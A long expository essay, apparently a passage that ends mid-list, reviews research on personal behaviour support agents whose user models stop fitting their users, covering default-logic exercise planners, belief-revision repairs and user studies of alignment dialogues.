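# When a personal agent's model of its user no longer fits the user

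## What a user model is and how it comes to misfit the user

A personal agent is software that advises one person over weeks or months, for example on when to exercise, what to eat or how to schedule a busy week. To tailor its advice to that person, the agent needs a record of their goals, preferences, habits and circumstances, which researchers call a user model. People and the world around them change, but the model stays the same until something updates it.

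*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented user called John. In their first conversation, John tells an exercise agent his ideal schedule and asks for reminders. After a while he gets tired of the schedule, but the reminders keep coming. In a longer version of the story, from Chen's doctoral thesis *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (2026), John runs on Mondays, cycles on Thursdays and does home fitness on Saturdays every week. When he complains, the agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He is still motivated, but he wants more variety, including some swimming and yoga, and suggestions in a less predictable order.

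The agent is working properly and doing what John asked for, but he no longer wants it. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment, a word that more often refers to AI systems at odds with human values in general. "User misalignment" is a clearer name for a mismatch between the agent's support and what this user needs or wants. John's agent is a behaviour support agent, which suggests actions to help a user reach goals the user has set. The conversation in which he and the agent find and repair the mismatch is an alignment dialogue.

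### Rules, notes and learned profiles

Some user models consist of explicit rules. *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example for an agent that finds time for exercise. The model contains a goal (exercise once a day), some habits (jogging at any time, the gym only in the morning, afternoon coffee with a friend if the friend is free) and an order of preference (jogging before the gym). The agent works out which days are consistent with all of this and suggests one. If the suggestion is bad, the fault can in principle be traced to a particular rule.

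ChatGPT keeps notes instead. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes "saved memories", which the user has asked the assistant to keep, from "chat history", which since April 2025 has meant insights that the software gathers from past conversations. In an example from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, a user has said they like Thai food, and this may affect the answer when they later ask what to have for lunch. An assistant's memory system is the part that stores such information and supplies it in later conversations.

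A user model can also be a profile that software learns by watching the user. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that observes one person's work, collects detailed rules about particular situations, and then has a language model condense them into a short account of what the person is trying to do and when they like help. One profile describes a user who prefers an explanation to having the assistant silently take over the task. The language model is instructed not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference, which is sensible because many people regularly use software they don't like.

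A note is only as current as the remark it records, and even a recent remark can mislead. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) cites research in which the preferences people stated at the start of a session often diverged from what they later did, and drifted over time. A learned profile can be updated automatically, but only from what the user does, so someone who wants to quit smoking still has a smoker's behavioural record until the day they quit. Chen and colleagues think this is a serious defect in an agent meant to help someone change their behaviour.

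### What fails to match what

Chen and colleagues sort user misalignments by asking which two things have come apart. They make three comparisons:

- The agent's support against what the user needs or wants. A need, in their usage, is a means to a goal that the agent is there to promote. John may need a reminder to exercise, or advice on when and how.
- The user model against the self-model, which is the user's own understanding of what they need and want. The agent has John down for cycling on Thursdays, and John now thinks of himself as someone who would rather swim.
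- The user's actual behaviour against their desired behaviour, which is what they want to be doing. John wants to exercise and stays on the sofa.

On their account, comparing support with needs is the broadest of these and includes the others, partly for causal reasons. A wrong user model matters because it tends to produce wrong support. Time on the sofa matters because it may mean that John needs more or different support, or that he has quietly changed his goals and the user model is out of date. Chen's thesis describes fitting support as the purpose, the user model as the means, and behaviour that departs from the plan as the trigger for a conversation.

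The rest of the reason is that the agent cannot inspect John's self-model, which is in his head. It can therefore never be certain that its user model agrees with his self-model, or that what John does is what he wants to be doing. John, however, can say that the schedule doesn't suit him. This is why Chen and colleagues make the user the final authority on whether a misalignment exists. That is a reasonable choice for an exercise planner, though it assumes that users notice when their support no longer fits and say so.

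### Where the mismatch comes from

On the same account, a mismatch can arise because the agent reasons badly, because the user model was wrong from the start, or because something has changed. Wolff and colleagues give examples from their exercise planner. The planner reasons badly if it assumes that an activity can happen only once a day, when the user would happily jog in both the morning and the afternoon. The user model is wrong from the start if it ranks jogging above the gym for someone who has always preferred the gym.

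If that person used to prefer jogging and has since switched to the gym, the agent's entry is wrong because the preference changed. When the advice fails, the agent holds the same wrong entry whether it was mistaken from the start or became outdated, and Wolff and colleagues use the same examples for both cases. The cause still matters because correcting an original mistake may settle the question for good, while a preference that has changed once can change again.

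Chen and colleagues then divide changes by what it is that changes. It may be the context, meaning circumstances outside the user that bear on what support fits: it rains on a running day, or there is a birthday party and the diet plan doesn't allow for cake. It may be the user's internal state, their own passing condition, such as stress, mood, tiredness or illness. Chen gives the example of Sarah, whose app tells her to go for a run when she has come out of work too stressed for anything but light exercise. Or it may be the desired behaviour itself, as with John and his schedule. (Wolff and colleagues worked out a formal repair for each kind.)

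Users can also have preferences about how the agent itself behaves. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) points out that the right amount of independence for an assistant may differ between a person's work and their private affairs, and that such preferences can change over time too.

Chen and colleagues raise the objection that tiredness could be treated as one more piece of context. They answer that context covers objective factors that affect the user without being part of the user, while internal state is the user's own condition. The distinction has practical consequences. An agent can get rain from a forecast and a meeting from a calendar, but it has to hear about Sarah's stress from Sarah unless it has some sensor to guess from.

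A user model also needs to separate internal state from desired behaviour. If Sarah's app responds to one bad afternoon by recording that she dislikes running, it turns a passing condition into a lasting error, because she hasn't given up running. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem how a system can distinguish a passing preference, such as a user's interest in a new hobby, from an enduring one, such as an expert's settled way of working. They criticise current approaches for treating personalisation as a static task. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same problem for an assistant that plans someone's busy week and can easily mistake a temporary constraint for a permanent preference.

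Even when a user explains why a suggestion is wrong, the agent may not know what it misunderstood. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, imagine an agent that recommends a run and a user who answers, "I don't want to go running because it is raining." Perhaps the agent failed to detect the rain. It might also have known about the rain but not that this user avoids wet runs where possible. Or perhaps the user wants running ruled out whenever it rains. An agent that only notes today's weather may make the same bad suggestion on the next wet day, while one that rules out running in the rain may withhold a run that the user would have accepted for lack of a better option.

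### Support that is right by accident

An agent can give good advice even when its user model is wrong. In another scenario from Chen, the agent suggests that John cycle to work for his health. John does so faithfully, but because cycling is better for the environment than driving. He thinks his exercise schedule already takes care of his health. The advice suits him even though the agent has recorded the wrong reason.

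Then a new bus stop opens in front of his house. The bus is also greener than driving, and it's more convenient than cycling, so John switches. The agent takes this to mean he has abandoned his health goal, and in one version of the scripted conversation it tells him it thought he wanted to be more active. He still does, and his other goals haven't changed either. The switch would have been easy to predict if the user model had contained his actual reason for cycling.

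While John was cycling, the agent could not discover its mistake from his behaviour, because he was doing what it advised and every ride seemed to confirm its model. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, describes what computer scientists call degeneracy, meaning that many different sets of goals would make any observed behaviour the best choice. Health-minded and green-minded commuters both cycle to work, so more days of cycling won't reveal which kind John is. A change of circumstances will, but by then the agent is already giving the wrong advice.

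John's bicycle is also an exception to the idea that comparing support with needs covers the other comparisons. The agent's user model disagrees with John's self-model the whole time, yet for months the support meets his needs. An agent that checks only whether its user seems satisfied will miss this kind of error.

### Wanting now and needing later

There is a further question about what counts as fitting a user in the first place. Gabriel lists six things with which an AI system might align:

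1. Instructions: what the user tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: what the user means by the instruction.
3. Revealed preferences: what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer.
4. Informed preferences: what the user would want if they were rational and had the facts.
5. Interest or well-being: what is objectively best for the user.
6. Values: what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

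Chen and colleagues reproduce the list without informed preferences, which leaves five items. Even in small matters, an agent's behavior can depend on which item it follows. In one of their scenarios, John doesn't feel like going to the gym. An agent that follows instructions drops the subject when he tells it to. An agent that follows revealed preferences may take the gym off the schedule after enough days like this. An agent that serves his well-being keeps pressing him, since exercise is good for him. The agent in the scenario reminds John over and over that he set the goal himself, until he tells it to stop being so annoying.

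Gabriel finds problems with every item. Following instructions too literally can harm the user, as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be irrational or misinformed. Revealed preferences include those of addicts, people who badly undervalue the future, and people who have learned to want little because they have had so little. Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but only if the agent corrects the preferences it observes, and someone has to decide on the corrections. Well-being is a better guard against self-harm, but it doesn't settle what to do when people's interests conflict. Gabriel leans towards values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that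 are merely instrumental.

For a personal agent, the most common form of the problem is a gap between what the user wants now and what they need later. Ziems and colleagues describe someone learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that learns from this behaviour will give those answers, while one that aims to help the person learn will offer hints and may irritate them. Neither approach is obviously wrong. People set up behaviour support agents partly because they expect to want something else later, so an agent that gives in to every passing wish is not much use to them. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an agent that holds them to an old goal may be enforcing one they no longer want.

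Chen and colleagues deliberately leave this open. They ask how a user would like to talk about the conflict, and leave it to be settled in conversation. This makes their definition of user misalignment somewhat loose. It refers to what the user "needs or wants", so it is unclear how to classify support that serves one and frustrates the other. In the gym scenario, for example, the nagging agent is faithful to John's goal, but Chen and colleagues still suggest that its pushiness might itself be a misalignment.

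### What a poor fit costs the user

The obvious harm is bad advice, which better memory doesn't automatically reduce. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for adhering to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. This helps users whose preferences haven't changed, but an agent that adheres more closely to John's old schedule is worse for him.

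Correcting the model also takes work. A ChatGPT user can ask for a change in conversation, which is easy enough if they know what needs changing. Fully removing a remembered fact is harder. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the fact, then remove it from anywhere else it appears, which can include the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. An agent could spare its user some of this by checking its assumptions more often, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that too many requests for confirmation also make an assistant less useful.

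Many users will do neither and will stop listening. Sarah often dismisses her app's suggestions. In *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Rho and colleagues, 2025), 12 people spent 14 days with an agent that checked in regularly about their daily plans. Participants at times resisted the agent or disengaged from it, and the researchers counted rigidity among its faults. The study was small and doesn't establish that rigidity made anyone disengage. A dismissed notification looks the same whether the user was ill, was caught in the rain or had changed their mind about running, so the agent learns very little from it about what to correct.

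## An exercise planner whose user can correct its reasoning

An agent can learn more from a rejected suggestion if it lets the user inspect its reasoning and correct the part that is wrong. Johanna Wolff, Victor de Boer, Dirk Heylen and Birna van Riemsdijk have designed an exercise planner that works this way. Two papers from 2024 describe its logic and the corrections a user could make, and a 2025 paper adds a conversation for working out which correction to make.

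### Rules that allow exceptions

The planner reasons in default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 to handle conclusions that usually hold but have exceptions. *Using Non-Monotonic Logics to Create a Dynamic Framework for a Behavior Support Agent* (Wolff, 2023) gives the example of someone who routinely swims on Wednesdays. On a Wednesday, the agent can reasonably conclude that the user will swim, but it withdraws that conclusion if it learns that the pool is closed. In ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so someone would have to list every exception in advance.

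A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

The agent draws the conclusion if it has established the prerequisite and nothing it accepts contradicts the justification. In the planner, the justification and the conclusion are always the same, so "Wednesday : Swim / Swim" means "if it is Wednesday and nothing rules out swimming, conclude that the user will swim". The sign ⊤ replaces the prerequisite when a rule doesn't need one.

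The agent starts with a set K of facts it treats as certain and a set D of default rules. Two rules can each be usable and still lead to incompatible conclusions, so there may be several places to end up. Each of these is called an extension: a set of conclusions that contains K, contains everything that follows from it, and leaves no usable rule unused. In symbols, for any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set such that:

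- K ⊆ Γ(S);
- Γ(S) contains all its own logical consequences;
- for every rule α : β / γ in D, if α ∈ Γ(S) and ¬β ∉ S, then γ ∈ Γ(S).

E is an extension if E = Γ(E). E appears on both sides because a rule's justification has to be consistent with everything the agent ends up concluding, including conclusions it draws later.

The last part is an ordering on the rules, which Delgrande and Schaub added in 2000. If δ1 < δ2, then δ2 has priority, and the agent may use δ1 only after it has used δ2 or found δ2 unusable. An extension E respects the ordering if the rules used to reach it can be arranged in a sequence that meets two conditions. First, higher-ranked rules come before lower-ranked ones. Second, if an unused rule outranks a used one, either the unused rule's prerequisite is missing from E, or its justification is contradicted by K together with the conclusions drawn earlier in the sequence.

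### How the agent arrives at a run

Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic*, illustrate this with an agent that recommends one workout a day. The workout should be harder if the user's blood pressure is high, which is an assumption made for the example. Today it is high, so K contains:

- BP, meaning that the user's blood pressure is high;
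- a limit of one goal and one activity per day;
- HI → (Run ∨ Weights), so a higher-intensity workout means running or weight training;
- LI → (Walk ∨ Yoga), so a low-intensity workout means walking or yoga.

There are seven default rules:

| Rule | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| δ1 | ⊤ : ¬BP / ¬BP | Assume normal blood pressure |
| δ2 | BP : HI / HI | With high blood pressure, aim for higher intensity |
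| δ3 | ⊤ : LI / LI | Aim for low intensity |
| δ4 | ⊤ : Walk / Walk | Suggest a walk |
| δ5 | ⊤ : Yoga / Yoga | Suggest yoga |
| δ6 | ⊤ : Run / Run | Suggest a run |
| δ7 | ⊤ : Weights / Weights | Suggest weight training |

Rules about context outrank rules about goals, which outrank rules about activities. Higher intensity outranks low intensity (δ3 < δ2). This user prefers yoga to walking (δ4 < δ5) and running to weights (δ7 < δ6).

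Without the ordering there are four extensions: {HI, Run}, {HI, Weights}, {LI, Yoga} and {LI, Walk}. The agent could even choose an activity before a goal. If it chose yoga first, it could not choose running or weights that day, so only the easier goal would be possible.

With the ordering, the agent has to proceed like this:

1. It considers δ1 and can't use it, because K already contains BP.
2. It uses δ2, since BP is a fact and nothing contradicts HI. The limit of one goal now makes δ3 unusable.
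3. HI requires running or weights, and the limit of one activity excludes walking and yoga.
4. It uses δ6 before δ7 and concludes Run, which excludes weights.

Only {HI, Run} remains. The agent could reach {HI, Weights} only by using the weights rule while the running rule was still available, and it could reach the two low-intensity extensions only by skipping δ2 when nothing blocked it. If several extensions had remained, the agent would have needed another way to choose among them, which Wolff and colleagues simply assume it has.

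### The available corrections

A user who doesn't want the run can change any part of this. The operations come from belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs without leaving it contradictory:

- **Remove (K ÷ φ)** takes out the sentence φ, along with enough of the rest that φ no longer follows.
- **Revise (K ∗ φ)** puts φ in and takes out whatever contradicts it.
- **Add or delete a rule (D + δ, D ÷ δ)** changes the defaults, and the ordering has to change to match.
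- **Add a possibility (T +1 φ)**, where T is the whole theory, keeps every existing extension and makes sure that at least one extension contains φ.

Removing a sentence is weaker than replacing it with its opposite. If the agent no longer knows that it is dry outside, it may still assume so by default and recommend the same run.

Wolff and colleagues prove that their updates to the blood-pressure agent always leave at least one consistent extension, but they can't guarantee that any extension will respect the ordering of the rules. Suppose a user has a rule for having coffee with a friend and a rule for walking home after coffee, and ranks the walk above the coffee. The agent must deal with the walk rule before it uses the coffee rule, but the walk rule can't apply until there has been coffee. Adding rules or rankings can create this problem, though deleting them never does. Wolff and colleagues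 see such a clash as a sign that the agent was set up inconsistently, which seems right, but they concede that users may find the requirements hard to understand.

### Ten mismatches and their repairs

The other 2024 paper uses the scheduling planner from the previous section. The planner schedules one morning and one afternoon. The user can jog or read in either, go to the gym in the morning, or have coffee with a friend in the afternoon. The planner assumes the friend is busy. K allows only one activity at a time and each activity at most once a day, and it requires some exercise. Jogging ranks above the gym in the morning, and coffee ranks above reading in the afternoon.

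This gives three schedules: jog then read, gym then jog, and read then jog. The gym appears in one of them, even though it ranks below jogging, because the day's only jog is in the afternoon. Gym then read is missing because the preferred morning jog would still have been available.

Wolff and colleagues go through ten kinds of mismatch, following the causes that Chen and colleagues distinguish:

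| What is wrong | Example | Repair | Schedules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge of the world | An activity can happen twice a day | Remove the once-a-day fact | jog/jog, jog/read, read/jog |
| 2. Belief about the world | The gym isn't possible | Delete the gym rule | jog/read, read/jog |
| 3. Goal in the user model | The user also plans to read | Add the reading goal and the ways to meet it | jog/read, read/jog |
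| 4. Preference in the user model | In the morning the user prefers the gym | Reverse the ranking | gym/read, gym/jog, read/jog |
| 5. Known context | The friend is free | Revise K with that fact | jog/coffee, gym/jog, read/jog |
| 6. New context | The user won't jog in the rain | Add rain to K, and a rule about it | gym/read |
| 7. Internal state, user certain | The user is too ill to exercise | Revise K with "no exercise" | read in the morning or the afternoon |
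| 8. Internal state, user undecided | Could jogging be avoided? | Add a possibility | the original three, plus gym/read |
| 9. Changed goal | As in 3 | As in 3 | As in 3 |
| 10. Changed preference | As in 4 | As in 4 | As in 4 |

(The published results contain two slips, corrected here. The formula for the first repair negates the one-activity-at-a-time fact, although the schedules listed are those for dropping the once-a-day fact. The results for the free friend leave out gym then jog.)

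The planner has no information about rain and no rule for handling it, so the user must add both. The user adds the fact Rain to K, then adds the rule "Rain : ¬Jog / ¬Jog" for both morning and afternoon, ranked above the jogging rules. This rules out both jogs. K still requires exercise, so the user goes to the gym in the morning and reads in the afternoon, since reading is the only option left. When the rain stops, removing Rain from K brings jogging back, and the rule stays in place for the next time it rains.

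In the blood-pressure agent, handling the same complaint takes five updates, because no operation edits an existing rule. The user records the rain, adds an assumption that it is normally dry, deletes the running rule, adds a new one that requires dry weather, and restores its ranking above weights. The agent then recommends weights. Each step is simple, but few people would probably do all five on their phone before work.

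Reversing the preference removes morning jogs from every schedule, although the user only said that they liked the gym more. The planner may now propose a morning jog only if the gym is unavailable, and the only thing that can rule out the gym in the morning is reading, which also rules out the jog.

The once-a-day repair also has a side effect. An afternoon jog no longer excludes a morning one, so the preferred morning jog is always available and the gym disappears from the plan. A user who asked to be allowed to jog twice a day would probably not expect that.

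Repairs can also interfere with each other. Deleting the gym rule stops the planner from choosing the gym by default, but the gym remains on the list of ways to meet the exercise goal. If the user then adds the rain rule, both jogs are ruled out, the goal still requires exercise, and it follows that the user goes to the gym. The safer repair would be to record as a fact that the gym is impossible. In their blood-pressure paper, Wolff and colleagues assume for simplicity that there is only one misalignment at a time, and this example suggests that their approach depends a fair amount on that assumption.

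### When a sick day deletes the goal

Illness is the most troublesome of the ten cases. The user is certain that they won't exercise today, so the planner revises K with "no morning jog, no gym, no afternoon jog". But K already contains the sentence that the user exercises today, and another that this goal fails if none of those three activities takes place. The three sentences can't all be true. The revision has to accept the new one, so it must remove at least one of the old ones.

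If the update removes the user's goal, the planner no longer requires exercise. If it removes the link between the goal and the activities, the planner counts the goal as met on a day the user spends in bed. Wolff and colleagues warn that this kind of update may remove sentences that express or regulate the user's goals, but they don't examine the consequences after the sick day.

Suppose the user recovers and someone removes the ban on exercise, but the deleted sentence isn't restored. At first nobody would notice, because reading can fill only half the day and the alternatives are jogging and the gym, so every schedule still happens to include exercise. Then one day the friend is free, and the planner can propose a morning of reading and an afternoon of coffee, which the goal used to exclude. By then the illness may be weeks in the past, and the user has little reason to connect it to the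 new schedule.

The weaker update avoids this if the user only wants to know whether they could skip jogging. It keeps the three original schedules and adds a fourth, going to the gym and then reading, which meets the exercise goal, so nothing has to be deleted. But the user's own ranking had excluded the new schedule, and the planner still needs a way to choose among the four.

However, it can't do the same for a day without any exercise. Every extension contains all of K, including the goal, so a rest day can't even become an option until K changes. Someone who feels slightly unwell and wants to see what a day off would look like therefore has the same problem as someone with flu. The blood-pressure paper also lists adapting this operation to ordered rules as future work, so its formal basis is weaker than that of the others.

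The blood-pressure agent handles illness better, though Wolff and colleagues don't discuss illness in that example. Its goals are default rules, not facts. If the user adds "no walking, yoga, running or weights" to K, neither goal is attainable and the agent stops pursuing them for the day, but δ2 and δ3 remain unchanged. When someone removes the sentence, the agent recommends a run again. The drawback is that the agent drops a default goal without telling the user whenever the facts exclude it. A goal in K would at least produce a contradiction, which the agent could show the user before deleting anything.

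That matters more for some users than others. Wolff's 2023 research plan considers an agent for people who have diabetes or are at risk of it. It proposes letting them change their preferred exercise but not delete the goal of being active. In the scheduling planner, a user could delete that goal by reporting a cold.

### Exceptions that should expire

Illness is one example of a more general problem, that the planner can't record how long a change should last. In another example from the blood-pressure paper, the user can't run because their usual route is under construction. They can add ¬Run to K or delete the running rule, and either way the agent recommends weights. When the route reopens, removing ¬Run restores the old advice, along with the preference for running over weights. Deleting the rule, however, means the user no longer considers running an option, and someone would have to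 write and rank the rule again to restore it.

The agent can't tell from today's refusal which of these the user has in mind, and a wrong guess does no visible harm until the route reopens.

Even ¬Run stays in K until someone removes it. The same is true of a goal called Rest, which Wolff and colleagues add to the blood-pressure agent in a further example. They rank it above the other goals and attach no conditions "for now". As written, this goal would make the agent recommend rest every day from then on. The scheduling planner has a related gap. The user in the third scenario plans to read every Saturday, but the planner represents only a single day, so the goal becomes "read at least once", without the Saturday condition.

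Wolff and colleagues list time among the concepts still to add to the scheduling planner, and both the blood-pressure paper and the 2025 paper leave temporary exceptions to future work. An expiry date would work for road works with a published end, but it would help less with a cold, since the user doesn't know how long that will last either.

### Finding the entry to correct

Both 2024 papers assume that the agent and the user can identify the cause of a mismatch together. The 2025 paper proposes a realignment dialogue for doing so. Its example agent believes that it isn't raining and that the user wants one workout. It may suggest a run if it is dry, or the rowing machine in any weather, and the user prefers running. The agent therefore suggests a run, and the user objects. The conversation then goes as follows:

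1. The agent states the goal, the activity and the context behind its suggestion.
2. The user picks out the piece that is wrong.
3. If that piece follows from K, the agent shows the smallest set of facts that implies it, and the user removes whatever shouldn't be there.
4. If the piece was only an assumption, the agent asks what the user would have wanted instead. The user can name an alternative or answer "anything except" the original.

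What happens after step 4 depends on why the agent didn't choose the alternative:

- If the alternative was possible but ranked lower, the agent shows the ranking and the user can change it.
- If no rule leads to the alternative, the agent asks when it should apply and how it ranks, and adds a rule.
- If something contradicts the alternative, the agent shows the smallest set of information responsible, and the conversation returns to step 2.
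- If a rule exists but its condition isn't met, the agent names the condition. The user can declare it true or repeat step 4 for the condition itself.

Consider again the user who says, "I don't want to go running because it is raining." If the agent has missed the rain, the dialogue works well. The user picks out "it is not raining", the agent finds that sentence in K, and the user removes it. The running rule loses its prerequisite and the agent suggests rowing. (An agent that assumes dry weather by default, as the repaired blood-pressure agent does, would need to be told about the rain as well.)

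Now suppose the user would rather not run in the rain. The agent knows that it is raining, but its rule for running doesn't mention the weather. The user selects "run" and asks for rowing instead. Rowing was possible but ranked lower, so the agent offers to change the ranking. That ranking applies in all weather, so if the user accepts, the agent will rank rowing above running on dry days too.

A user who never wants to run in the rain might answer "anything except running", which the agent interprets as a request to enforce "no run". That rule is also too broad, because the user did not object to running in dry weather. None of the steps Wolff and colleagues list lets the user add "only when it is dry" to an existing rule, although the user's remark contains that information.

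The logic can express the difference between "avoid it if possible" and "never". In the scheduling planner, a default rule against jogging in the rain means "avoid it if possible". If it rains and the gym is closed, the exercise goal overrides the default and the planner schedules a jog in the rain. A fact in K saying that rain excludes jogging means "never", so in the same situation it contradicts the goal and no schedule is possible. The representation is therefore adequate here, and the weak point is translating an ordinary English sentence into the right entry.

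In the dialogue, the user can ask why the agent didn't suggest something else, but not what would happen if they changed an entry, because the agent would have to recompute its advice for every such question. Someone about to drop the once-a-day rule therefore gets no warning of side effects such as the gym disappearing. Recomputing seems worthwhile to provide that warning, since the planner has only two slots and four activities.

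### Are explicit rules worth the trouble?

Wolff objects to learned user models because they usually don't represent concepts such as "prefers the gym" explicitly. A user who changes their mind has no entry to edit and can't tell what effect new input will have. If the model uses explicit rules, the user can edit the relevant rule, and the agent can trace its advice back to it. The agent can also use a correction without waiting for the user's behaviour to change.

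I find this persuasive about access but less so about predictability. Even in an example that fits on one page, the gym disappears after a correction that has nothing to do with it. Explicit rules do let the user find out why. The contrast with learned models is also less sharp than it was, because the desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* condenses what it has learned into a written profile that a person could read. But a language model that acts on the profile produces no proof connecting a particular sentence to a particular suggestion.

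The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules. The blood-pressure agent needs seven of them, plus facts and rankings, to choose among four activities, and a real user has many more activities and reasons for avoiding them. An earlier design by Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Using Autoepistemic Logics for Understandable and Flexible User-Models*, starts from limited input and fills the gaps with assumptions about the user's reasoning, which the agent can later reject. This reduces the initial work, but someone still has to supply the assumptions. Wolff and colleagues suggest that data-driven methods could help by recognising behaviour patterns and preferences, and they hope eventually to bring the results into the logical framework. That would probably be the most practical arrangement, as long as the user can correct the learned entries too.

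Users should not be able to change every entry. The 2025 paper notes that letting them do so could stop the agent from working properly or create safety risks. It leaves open how to explain protected entries to someone who wants to change them.

The largest gap is that Wolff and colleagues had not tried the dialogue with users. They argue that its explanations are correct because they come from formal proofs, and compact because the agent gives them in small steps. Neither property shows that a person can find the faulty piece in step 2. Wolff notes in the research plan that many people with diabetes have low health and technical literacy, so this is a serious question for one of the design's intended uses.

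Two related projects aim to build a usable system. Chen's thesis describes a prototype for people with type 2 diabetes, which Chen, Wolff and six others presented in 2024. The prototype turns a remark such as "I love walking" into an entry in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about the user. It then uses medical knowledge to choose a type of intervention, and the user's preferences and circumstances to choose a specific activity. It can hold back its recommendation if it needs more information. The conversation follows hand-written rules, and the thesis describes the reasoning in terms of knowledge graphs without mentioning default logic. The prototype had not yet been evaluated with a diverse range of users. *Behaviour Change Support with KG-Enhanced LLMs* (2025) outlines Ilke Asal's doctoral project at VU Amsterdam, which runs until September 2029. The project aims to connect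 a knowledge graph of a specific user to a dialogue agent built on a language model.

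## Studies of agents that ask why their advice was not followed

The realignment dialogue that Wolff and colleagues designed begins when a user objects to a suggestion. Some users will skip a suggested run without objecting, and the agent then has to guess the reason or ask for it. Pei-Yu Chen and colleagues at Delft and Twente, two Dutch universities, have studied how the conversation might go when the agent asks, how people feel about it, and how much useful information it produces.

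### The case for asking

Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, imagine a user called Anna who wants to eat less sugar. Her agent adjusts the options in her online grocery shop, but she still puts sweets in her basket. They may be for her birthday party, or she may have given up on the goal. The basket looks the same either way. If the sweets are for the party, the user model needs at most a note about birthdays, but otherwise the agent is promoting a goal that Anna no longer has.

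Records of behaviour don't show what a user wishes to do, as with the smoker who wants to quit, or why they act as they do, as with John's cycling. In *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) likewise note that, in navigation aids for visually impaired people, a log of past journeys shows a traveller's route but not that they chose it for safety.

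Chen and colleagues also worry about manipulation. An app that personalises its advice from behavioural data can steer people towards its owner's ends without their noticing, whereas people can at least see when they are being asked a question. This point is fair but limited, because a conversation about someone's lapses also reveals when they are most open to pressure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that designers could exploit those moments.

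When Chen and colleagues described the idea to potential users, many asked why the system couldn't just learn from their behaviour automatically. The researchers conjecture that tracking reduces the user's privacy and asking takes the user effort, while an agent that does neither will probably misunderstand the user. Participants differed in how much tracking or questioning they would accept, so no single setting is likely to suit everyone.

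### How the conversation goes

An alignment dialogue has three stages in their design:

1. Initiation. The agent starts the conversation when it notices that the user hasn't followed the plan, or at a regular check-in. The user can also start it.
2. A conversation about support. The two reschedule or cancel the activity, or the agent tries to persuade the user to go ahead. The dialogue can stop here if that settles the matter, or if more persuasion would only annoy the user.
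3. A conversation about the user model. The agent asks about the user's motives and what matters to them, then updates its model or drops the subject.

Suppose John won't run because it is raining. Moving the run to tomorrow solves today's problem, but the agent learns little from it. If the agent keeps asking why, it may learn that John values comfort, which would also help it choose activities on cold or icy days. The stages can overlap, since a permanent change to the schedule changes both the support the agent gives and its user model.

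The third stage distinguishes this from an ordinary reminder app with a snooze button, and it is also the part people liked least.

### What the focus groups disliked

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, showed written conversations to 13 adults, with an average age of 26, in two online groups of seven and six. The participants read six scenarios about John, imagined themselves in his place, and read one version of each conversation or compared two. In four scenarios, John departs from his plan because of rain, his mood, a birthday party or a change in what he wants to do. The other two cover the cycling commute, where the advice is right by accident, and the agent that keeps nagging him about the gym.

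Participants generally wanted the agent to start the conversation, as long as the user could influence it. They preferred an agent that offered an alternative, such as exercising less or on another day, to one that simply accepted the lapse. Most disliked the versions in which the agent probed for deeper reasons. They found the probing annoying or irrelevant, even when they understood its purpose.

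Participants especially disliked it when the agent mentioned values. They thought it sounded passive-aggressive or sarcastic, even when it only acknowledged that something mattered to John. One said that a version of the dialogue "just gives me guilt", and paraphrased the agent as asking whether health was more important than comfort. Others objected to particular phrases. They felt that "cheat meal" implied John was doing something wrong, and that a "bland diet" after the party sounded like a punishment.

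Chen and colleagues don't know why the questions about values caused such irritation. The questions may be too abstract, too personal too soon, or badly timed. They also suggest that people hear a request for an explanation as a demand for a justification. That seems the most likely reason when the question follows a lapse, since "Why didn't you go to the gym?" is rarely neutral even when a person asks it.

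Participants also found it weird when the agent asked whether the lapse was a one-off, but the answer would help the agent judge how long an exception should last. The exercise planner in the previous section had no way to record that duration.

Participants' reactions varied. One preferred a version because it tried to understand their reasoning. One wanted the agent to ask about exercise every time, even when they were tired, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. Another would uninstall an app that carried on after being told to stop. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent should show empathy, offer alternatives, explain its advice and let users choose its manner. The study had 13 young adults read scripts, so its findings can suggest design ideas but can't show how common each reaction is.

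### An experiment with three kinds of question

The 2025 experiment put people into a conversation with a working chatbot. Chen and colleagues recruited 234 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 83% were under 35 and 69% had a university degree. Each participant told the chatbot one health goal and three situations in which they might find it hard to keep to it. The chatbot picked one situation at random and asked about it in one of three ways, also assigned at random:

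- Why-questions. The chatbot asked what had influenced the choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave and "Why is that?" Participants typed their answers. The method comes from laddering interviews, in which a researcher keeps asking why until the answers reach a person's values.
- Topic questions. The chatbot asked which social aspects, contextual aspects and personal values had contributed to the choice. It defined each term, and participants again typed their answers.
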